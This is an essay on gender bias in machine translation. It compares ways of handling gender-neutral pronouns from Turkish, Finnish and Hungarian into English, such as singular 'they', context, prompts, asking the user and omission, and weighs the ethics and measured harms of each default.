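In one of their examples, somebody wonders whether Fusako is all right and adds that "she must have reconciled with her husband". The researchers treated "she" as correct because Fusako is a Japanese woman's name. They did not count names that both women and men use. Rarrick and colleagues are stricter and treat no name as marking gender. A name like Fusako or Beyza is usually much better evidence of gender than a job title, but it isn't proof. A program also has to recognize the name, which is harder when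 the name comes from a third language.

Sometimes the text gives no clue to a person's gender, as when a patient writes one line about a doctor. In other cases the text does not refer to a particular person. A rule about what a doctor must do if "he or she" makes a mistake applies to every doctor, so more context would not make "he" or "she" alone correct.

Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal measured how much context helps. They translated each of their 1,734 subtitle sentences, about half of which were about women, first alone and then with a passage that revealed the person's gender. When a sentence was translated alone, they accepted "he/she", "he/she/it" or no pronoun. When the passage was included, they accepted the correct pronoun or no pronoun.

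| System | Accepted without context | Accepted with context |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 72.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemini | 28.2% | 95.1% |
| DeepL | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| ChatGPT | 3.4% | 98.0% |

Google Translate was the best system without context and the worst with it, probably because it can show both "he" and "she" translations for a single sentence but not for a longer passage. Given the passage, it mostly wrote "he", and always writing "he" would have been right about half the time. ChatGPT almost always chose the right pronoun when the passage contained clues, but guessed when it had none.

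Real documents are harder than this test, because the researchers chose passages that contained a clear clue, and the subtitles came from public collections that developers may have used for training. But the researchers counted singular "they" as wrong, so accepting it could have raised the scores for translations made without context.

Even a clear clue requires some reasoning. Zahraei and Emami tested an Indonesian sentence in which an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity. GPT-4 and Google Translate wrote "she" instead of "he", apparently linking the food to the chef rather than using the link between zero gravity and the astronaut.

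Using context well does not remove the bias that appears when the context doesn't indicate gender. Rescigno and colleagues found that two systems based on large language models still used masculine forms far more often than feminine ones in Italian when the English gave no clue. A system that reads the whole document therefore still needs a rule for people whose gender the document doesn't indicate.

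### Giving instructions to a chat model

Users of a chat model who know a person's gender can state it in the prompt, for example by writing that the doctor is a woman before pasting in the Turkish text. This works like the gender tag in Google's 2018 system, except that the tag applied to the whole sentence, while an instruction can specify that the doctor is a woman and the nurse is a man.

*Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to make the model connect each person with a gender before it translates. The prompt contains worked examples that first list a person in the source text and the gender to use, then give a translation with matching forms. The model follows the same steps for the new text.

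This method suits a text that contains a clue to the person's gender. It could make the translation of "o bir doktor" worse, because the first step in every example is to infer a gender from the source, and this sentence contains no clue. The model might then present a guess as a conclusion.

Users can also ask for neutral wording. The instruction should apply only when the source leaves the gender open, since "My mother has already made her decision" should not become "My parent has already made their decision". *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) deals with this by giving language models four worked examples, two with gendered translations and two with neutral ones. The model has to label each case as well as translate it. The researchers used this method to translate into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek.

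Such instructions do not always work, and they can introduce other mistakes. *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?* (2025) prompted language models to use gender-neutral first-person forms in Amazon product reviews. The prompt reduced gender bias but also caused a number of errors. According to Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal's summary, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* reported an earlier test from English into Italian in which ChatGPT often left out the feminine and neutral alternatives even when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

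Neutral wording is much easier in English than in Italian, though. The closest evidence for Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian is the rewriting test by Rarrick and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 nearly always managed to replace the gendered pronouns in a finished English translation with "they". The model did not have to decide whether neutral wording was appropriate, but the result suggests that a language model can write neutral English when given a precise instruction, and that lack of ability is not why "they" is rare in ordinary translations.

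### Asking the user

Most people who paste a sentence into a translator do not think to add the doctor's gender, especially if they cannot read the English well enough to notice the problem. Ghosh and Caliskan therefore recommend that a translation program ask for clarification when the text lacks enough context. A program could ask whether the doctor is a man or a woman, and offer neutral wording to anyone who does not know or would rather not answer.

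The program needs to ask only one question per person, however many pronouns refer to that person. Six sentences about six different people have 64 possible versions, and six answers are enough to select the right one. The program first has to work out which pronouns refer to the same person. If it grouped them wrongly, it would apply the user's answer to the wrong person.

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) describes a less intrusive way to ask the user. Its model produces all the grammatically correct gendered versions of a translation, so that an interface can let the user choose between them with little effort. If "the nurse" is translated as "enfermera", for example, the user could switch to "enfermero". The model needs no extra components and takes no more computation to run. But users who do not know the target language may not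 realize that they should check the word.

Asking the user takes the same effort whether the answer is "woman" or "man". A program that never asks also creates work, because someone has to correct its wrong guesses. *What the Harm?* (2024) studied this work by having people edit translations as if the texts referred to them. The same Italian, Spanish or German output was edited once for a woman and once for a man, so that any difference in effort came from gender. Dawkins and colleagues cite the study to illustrate the extra burden on women who have to correct machine translations.

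Asking the user fails when they don't know the answer, as with a message from a stranger about a colleague. Jakobson's English speaker might also find the question irrelevant or indiscreet. In a report that mentions 50 people, even one question per person would be too many for most users.

### Leaving the pronoun out

In 2018, Google avoided choosing between "he" and "she" in Gmail's Smart Compose by leaving gendered pronouns out of its suggestions. According to Engadget, Google's employees had tried other solutions, but none worked as well.

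Smart Compose can easily leave out a pronoun because it does not have to suggest anything. The person writing the email knows whom it is about and can type "she". A translator has to translate the whole sentence, so leaving out the pronoun usually means rewording. "Ağlıyordu" ("he or she was crying") could become "Was crying" in a diary or a text message. In a formal report, the translator would have to repeat a noun, as in "The patient was crying", which works only if the text identifies the person as a patient.

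Rewording can also remove information. "The help has been invaluable" is a smooth translation of "Onun yardımı paha biçilmezdi", but it doesn't show that the help came from a particular person. Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal accepted every translation that had no pronoun, so a system gets credit for leaving the pronoun out even if the English is awkward.

### Documents, subtitles and automated use

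The table compares the methods for translation into English:

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular "they" | Keeps gender open but can hide the number | Usually good, confusing with several people | None |
| "He/she" | Keeps the number but mentions only two genders | Clumsy when repeated | None |
| Context | Correct if the text has a clear clue | Natural | Supplying the whole text |
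| Instruction with the gender | Correct if the user knows | Natural | One instruction per person |
| Question | Correct if the user knows | Natural | One answer per person |
| Omission | Keeps gender open but can hide who is meant | Good in notes, often awkward elsewhere | None |

In documents, it is best to start with context, since a long text often contains a clue to a person's gender, which the program can use for every later pronoun that refers to them. Asking the user is worth their time for a few important people, such as the subject of a biography. Showing a feminine and a masculine version of every sentence, as Google does for single queries, would be unmanageable.

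Subtitles leave little room for "he/she", and viewers have no time to compare two versions. The picture often shows a character's gender, but a translation program that receives only the dialogue cannot use it. If the screen shows one woman, "they" may look strange to viewers, but "he" would be wrong. A list of the characters and their genders would solve most of these problems, and the subtitler could supply it once for the whole film.

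When translation runs without a user present, nobody can answer a question or choose between versions, and the output may go straight into a database or another translation program. When translating into English, the program could look for a clear clue to the person's gender and use singular "they" if it finds none, although a second program might then turn "they" into a plural. When translating into Spanish or French, it would also need neutral wording for the noun, which the systems that Dawkins and colleagues tested did not provide in Spanish even when the English used "they". If no such wording is available, the program has to write both endings or guess.

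## Which pronoun a translator ought to give

When "o bir doktor" appears without context, neither "he" nor "she" is a mistake, so a translator who has to choose needs a reason other than correctness. Researchers and developers have relied on four rules, sometimes without arguing for them. A translator can give the most likely gender, follow the proportions of men and women in society, balance the genders, or add no information that is missing from the source.

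### Give the likeliest gender

The case for writing "he" has three premises: the translation needs a gendered pronoun, every wrong pronoun is equally bad, and the translator knows which gender is more common among doctors. Given these premises, the translator should always write the pronoun for the more common gender, because any other policy produces more mistakes. Ordinary decoding comes close to this rule, but it relies on how often each gender appears in the training texts, not on how common each is among doctors.

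The arithmetic is sound, so an objection has to target a premise. In the earlier example, in which 70 of 100 doctors are men, always writing "he" produces 30 mistakes, all of them about women. Flipping a coin would produce about 50, of which 35 would be about men and 15 about women. A critic might reply that a wrong pronoun is worse for a woman, by some factor w. If the translator writes "he" in a share q of the sentences, the total cost is

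30wq + 70(1 − q)

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. The translator should always write "he" if w is below 70/30, or about 2.3, and always write "she" if w is above that. Giving extra weight to mistakes about women therefore doesn't justify mixing the two.

The objection works better if it concerns repetition. A male doctor never gets the wrong pronoun, while a female doctor gets it in every biography, reference and news report that somebody translates. If ten mistakes about one person are more than ten times as bad as one mistake, it is better to spread them out. Suppose, for example, that the harm to each doctor is the square of the share of wrong pronouns that the doctor gets. The total is then

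30q² + 70(1 − q)²

This is lowest at q = 0.7, so the translator should write "he" 70% of the time, which is also the share of men among the doctors.

Someone who defends choosing the most likely gender can answer that squaring the harm is only one possible assumption, and that spreading the mistakes raises their number from 30 to about 42. Most translation programs could not spread them anyway, because they always translate a sentence the same way. But the defender still has to explain why the same people should always get the wrong pronoun under a policy that suits everyone else.

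### Follow society's proportions

Prates and colleagues accept translations that are as unequal as society and object only to a tool that exaggerates the inequality. They acknowledge that if employment explained the pronouns, the case for revising the programs would be much weaker, and some of the blame would lie outside the companies. Farkas and Németh argue that most jobs do not have equal numbers of men and women, so a program that wrote "he" and "she" equally often would misdescribe them.

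Anyone who applies this rule has to decide which society to use. Google Translate's Hungarian results looked worse compared with American figures than with Hungarian ones, and Farkas and Németh see reasons to use either. Google first trained the service on United Nations and European Parliament documents, probably written mostly in English, but since 2014 it has also used contributions from its users. A Hungarian sentence may also be about someone in a third country, such as a doctor in Japan.

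The society described in training texts can be very different from the real one. Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, counted words in a sample of the English–German text that they used to train their systems. "Arzt" (male doctor) appeared 853 times and "Ärztin" (female doctor) 35 times, a ratio of about 24 to 1, although the article gives it as 38 to 1. In 2014, 45.5% of doctors in Germany were women. Part of the gap arises because German writers also use "Arzt" for doctors in general. A system that matched the proportions in these texts would make about 96% of doctors men, while one that matched the 2014 workforce would make 54.5% of them men. Even the ratio based on the workforce would soon be out of date, since women made up 58% of German medical students in 2017/18.

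People's ideas about a job don't simply reflect how many men and women do it, either. When Farkas and Németh asked survey respondents why they considered a job masculine or feminine, only 20% said they had gone by those numbers.

Even if everybody agreed on the right statistics, it would still be unclear why a fact about a group should decide the pronoun in a sentence about one person. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) quote the philosopher Rima Basu on a similar problem. In her example, past discrimination has made skin color a very good indicator that somebody is a staff member. It is morally wrong to assume that a particular person is staff because of their skin color, but ignoring the evidence risks inaccurate beliefs.

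A translator's guess is harder to defend than the one in Basu's example. The person in that example can keep the guess private and ask before acting on it. But if a translator guesses and writes "He is a doctor", English readers will think the Turkish speaker said the doctor was a man.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it applies to a service's whole output, not to single sentences. In the same way, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is accurate if it rains on 70% of such days. But the forecaster tells people the chance, while a reader who sees "he" gets no percentage and cannot tell whether the pronoun comes from the source or from a guess based on the census.

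### Balance the genders or counter the stereotype

Some people want translations to be fairer than the world that produced the training texts. They argue that translations influence how readers imagine doctors and nurses, that the usual image is unfair, and that a service with a huge audience should not strengthen it. They conclude that the service should write "she" as often as "he", or write "she" more often for jobs people associate with men.

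Tomalin and colleagues argue that a language system should be less biased than the society around it. They compare such a system to a speed camera, which can't stop a driver from speeding but encourages people to slow down. They also draw on the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that technology influences behavior whether or not its designers intend it to, so designers may as well aim for a good influence. They ask whether less sexist language technology would make people less sexist, but acknowledge the question without offering evidence that it would. They still favor less biased systems because these could help.

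Their own example shows the main objection. In February 2020, two months before Google began showing two translations for Finnish, Google Translate turned "Hän on lääkäri" into "She is a doctor" and "Hän on sairaanhoitaja" into "He is a nurse". Tomalin and colleagues think the stereotypes had flipped because of public criticism. Two sentences are too little evidence for that, but they show what a policy of countering stereotypes would produce. The translation would call a woman who works as a nurse "he", even though the Finnish supports "he" no better than "she".

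An even split also leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) criticizes the "binary thinking" behind methods for detecting gender bias in word embeddings. The same criticism applies to alternating between "he" and "she" for the sake of fairness.

Supporters of balancing have a good reply when grammar forces a choice. The source supports neither gender, so the translator might as well pick the one with better effects on readers. But this reply depends on effects that nobody in the argument has measured, and it does not apply to English sentences where "they" would work.

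Training on gender-balanced examples can be useful even if it doesn't balance a system's guesses. Tomalin and colleagues took a trained English–German system and trained it a little more on 388 sentences such as "The engineer finished her work", with a "his" and a "her" version for each of 194 occupations. They then tested it on WinoMT, whose English sentences mostly show the person's gender. The system got the gender right 78.3% of the time, up from 60.1%, but its BLEU score for general translation fell from 42.7 to 40.8. With a technique that limits how much a system forgets during extra training, it got the gender right 74.2% of the time and its BLEU score was 42.2.

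Some of the improvement came from job titles that appeared in both training and the test. When the researchers removed these titles, accuracy was 71.2%, still well above its starting level. The balanced sentences trained the system to give more weight to "her" when the source contained it, which is a different goal from writing "she" half the time when the source gives no clue to gender.

### Add nothing the source leaves out

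A translation should tell its readers what the source says. "O bir doktor" does not say whether the doctor is a man or a woman, and English can leave this open, so the translator should too. Prates and colleagues partly agree, even though they compare Google Translate with employment figures. They call it "a valid aim" to build tools that keep a text gender-neutral in languages that allow it, including English. For English, then, not exaggerating the gender gap in those figures is a minimum standard, not an ideal.

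Deery and Bailey argue that removing bias from language technology usually has a drawback. A model that links "nurse" with "she" accurately describes how people write. Removing the link loses information that could help people study or expose an injustice, but keeping it may spread the bias. Deery and Bailey call this a dilemma and recommend leaving the model alone and controlling its output.

Their dilemma hardly applies to "o bir doktor", because a neutral translation is both more accurate and less biased. The user asked what the Turkish sentence means, and it does not give the doctor's gender. "He is a doctor" may accurately reflect the habits of English writers, but researchers who want to study those habits can examine the model directly.

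The rule against adding to the source also forbids removing anything from it. Deery and Bailey use the example of a sentence telling wives to be as obedient as slaves. A translator who softened it would mislead readers about what the writer believed. The rule does not require translations to be pleasant or progressive, so it may disappoint someone who wants translation to improve society.

The most serious difficulty is that some languages require a choice, as Spanish does between "doctor" and "doctora". English, which allows "they", has a milder form of the problem. Turkish has only one third-person singular pronoun, "o", so using it conveys nothing about gender. Because English also has "he" and "she", a reader who sees "they" may wonder whether the writer is hiding the doctor's gender or means that the doctor is non-binary.

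"They" may add a hint that is not in the source, but "he" states a gender outright, which is worse by the same standard. Where the grammar requires a gender, the translator can show both forms or add a note, to avoid presenting a guess as the speaker's own words. If there is no room for either, the translator cannot follow the rule and has to use one of the others.

### A nurse, a narrator and a patient

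Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate two English sentences about a male nurse, "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." It translated them correctly into Turkish as "John'un erkek kardeşiyle tanıştın mı? O bir hemşire." When they translated the Turkish back into English, the second sentence became "She is a nurse."

The Turkish text uses "erkek kardeş", a male sibling, so all four rules lead to "he". Even the rule of choosing the most likely gender does, because it should be applied to John's brother, not to nurses in general. The rules give different results only when the first sentence is missing. Choosing the most likely gender then gives "she", which is wrong, and matching the workforce would also give "she" most of the time. A coin flip would be right half the time. Countering the stereotype would give "he", which is right for John's brother but wrong for most of his colleagues,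 while "They are a nurse" is correct for all of them.

A Finnish novel might never reveal its narrator's gender. The narration is easy to translate into English because "I" is neutral, but other characters' references to the narrator as "hän" are harder. A program that picks the most likely pronoun each time might write "he" when the narrator repairs a car and "she" when the narrator cries. Employment figures don't help with an invented person. Balancing could mean making half of all such narrators women, but even one "he" or "she" would spoil the book by giving the narrator a gender.

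When an author deliberately withholds a character's gender, a translation that picks "he" or "she" gives it away, though the mistake harms no group. Asking the author would not help, since the answer must not appear in the translation. Giving both forms also fails, because people don't say "he or she" about a friend in conversation. The translator has to use "they", repeat a name or rewrite the sentence. In Spanish even first-person narration is difficult, since "I am tired" is "estoy cansado" for a man and "estoy cansada" for a woman.

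A reader may act on a translated medical record. Suppose a Finnish hospital note about a patient with chest pain uses "hän" throughout, and a doctor abroad reads it in English. If slightly more men than women have the condition, a program that picks the more likely gender will write "he" for every woman who has it. The doctor may think the note belongs to somebody else, or compare a woman's blood test with the normal range for men. A service that matched its pronouns to the proportions of men and women over a thousand patients, or used each equally often, would still get many individual records wrong.

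Sometimes the medical facts settle the choice of pronoun almost completely. In the Korean test, Google's translation "He's on a period" was a mistake because the program did not use such a fact. A translator who writes "she" there is relying on evidence about this person's body, not about who usually does a job. There is no sharp line between facts that settle the pronoun and facts that only make one more likely, since a diagnosis can be much more common in one sex without being exclusive to it. In a medical record, though, a translator rarely needs to draw that line, because the translation can say "the patient" instead. "The patient takes a blood thinner" is normal clinical English, and it is clearer than "they", which could include a spouse the note has just mentioned. If the patient's sex matters for treatment, the doctor should get it from the record's sex field, which a translation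 program could also use.

### Measured and supposed harms

A wrong pronoun can lead to unequal treatment that deprives people of time, money or opportunities. It can also demean them, for example by implying that women are not doctors. Researchers call the first an allocative harm and the second a representational harm. Tomalin and colleagues refer readers to Kate Crawford's 2017 lecture *The Trouble with Bias* for an overview of the kinds of harm.

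Savoldi and colleagues, in *What the Harm?*, measured the unequal treatment by timing 88 people as they edited Google's translations from English to describe a woman or a man. Each set had 250 sentences in both versions, and nobody edited the same sentence twice. These are the total times in hours and minutes:

| Language and text | Editors | Feminine | Masculine | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
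| Italian, gender clear in the English | professionals | 2:58 | 2:11 | 36% |
| Italian, speakers talking about themselves | professionals | 2:33 | 1:27 | 76% |
| Italian, gender open | professionals | 2:38 | 0:57 | 178% |
| Spanish, gender open | professionals | 2:13 | 1:13 | 81% |
| German, gender open | professionals | 2:12 | 0:30 | 334% |
| Italian, gender open | students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 330% |

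On average, the feminine versions took about 35 seconds per sentence and the masculine ones about 16. Participants had to change 221 of the 250 feminine sentences but 64 of the masculine ones. The paper's summary says the feminine versions needed four times as many edits, but its results give averages of 12.74 and 3.98 edits per 100 words, which is closer to three times.

The extra work also costs somebody money. Savoldi and colleagues calculated the price of correcting 5,629 English words under two common payment schemes. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the customer pays €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one. If it depends only on length, both cost €177.30, and the translator does the extra work unpaid. The €25 difference is not very robust, because the higher rate starts at an edit rate of 10 and the feminine versions averaged 10.92. A slightly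 better translation would have removed the price difference, but the feminine versions would still have taken more work to correct.

The usual bias scores would not have predicted who had to do the most work. For each sentence, the researchers compared the gap in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions with the gap in editing, and found a correlation of only −0.19 (−1 would mean that one gap perfectly predicted the other).

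It is unclear how far these results apply to Turkish or Finnish. Every translated sentence in the study indicated a person's gender, and Savoldi and colleagues warn against generalizing to languages that mark gender differently. An English translation of a woman's Turkish biography may need only a few new pronouns, so correcting it should take less time. But a Turkish speaker with little English may not notice that the pronouns are wrong, whereas the professionals and students in the study knew what to look for.

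The evidence for demeaning depiction is of a different kind. McClure and Wald (2022) argue in *Algorithmic Microaggressions* that machine learning systems can inflict microaggressions, small slights whose harm adds up. A female doctor who keeps finding "he" in translations about her fits this description. Their argument concerns the kind of wrong she suffers, but it doesn't measure how the pronouns affect her or other readers.

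Deery and Bailey describe a further worry, that biased translations could become training data for later systems. Far more people see a service's translations than wrote the biased texts it learned from, and people tend to believe and repeat what they see often. Their own writing may then become more biased, and developers may train new models on it. Each step is plausible, but Deery and Bailey do not measure the whole loop. Developers could also collect machine translations directly from websites that publish them.

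A small calculation shows how the direct route could work. Suppose people write "he" for doctors in 70% of cases, a translation program always writes "he", and its output makes up a tenth of the next training collection. The share of "he" in the collection rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1, or 73%. The new program still writes "he" every time, so users would see no change. If people write "he" in only 49% of cases for another job, the program always writes "she", and the share of "he" falls to about 44%. In both cases, the existing majority grows. The main danger is therefore that today's majorities will outlast changes in how people write, not that the output will suddenly get worse.

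### Who sets the default

A human translator can discuss a pronoun with the client, but a company that offers translation to the public decides once for everybody. By 2018, more than 200 million people a day were using Google Translate, according to Prates and colleagues. Even if the company's engineers never discuss pronouns, it has a policy by default, because decoding will pick the most likely one. *Ethics and machine translation* argues more generally that the technology is not neutral but reflects the values of the people who develop it.

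Better research will not remove the need for judgment. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, describe bias and fairness as "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what the words should cover. For example, two engineers could accept every number in the Hungarian study and still choose different pronouns for a statistician.

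Outsiders have some influence. Deery and Bailey say that in a 2018 talk at Google they suggested offering users a choice of pronoun, though they assume people there were already discussing the idea. Journalists and campaigners pushed in the same direction. But none of them had a vote, and a company that responds to complaints will tend to fix the sentences that get attention. The reversed pronouns for the Finnish doctor and nurse may have been an example.

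Governments could set rules instead. Tomalin and colleagues ask whether the law should require systems to score well on bias as well as on general quality, but they don't answer. They are more definite that it would not work to require developers to deal with bias in their data before training, as the European Union's expert group on AI advised. When they tried this by removing sentences until the English side was balanced, the BLEU score fell from 42.7 to 38.2 and accuracy on gender fell from 60.1% to 47.9%. Many of the remaining German sentences still used masculine forms for people in general, which counting English words could not detect. A requirement about what users see would be easier to check and would leave engineers free to find a method that works.

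Such a requirement could be modest. Tomalin and colleagues, following Verbeek, want technology's influence to be as open as possible and to leave people as free as possible. For translation, this could mean that a company publishes its rule for pronouns that don't show gender, marks where its program has supplied one, and lets users change the setting. A hospital could then have the program write "the patient", and a publisher could have it leave every "hän" for an editor.

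Settings give control to the user, who is often not the person being described. John's brother may never see the translation that calls him "she", and he has no way to change it. The company has to choose the default with people like him in mind, because most users will never open the settings. This favors a neutral default in English, using "they" or repeating the noun. The translator would use "he" or "she" only when the text or the user supplies the gender. In Spanish or French, a company that can't find neutral wording could at least mark the gender as a guess.
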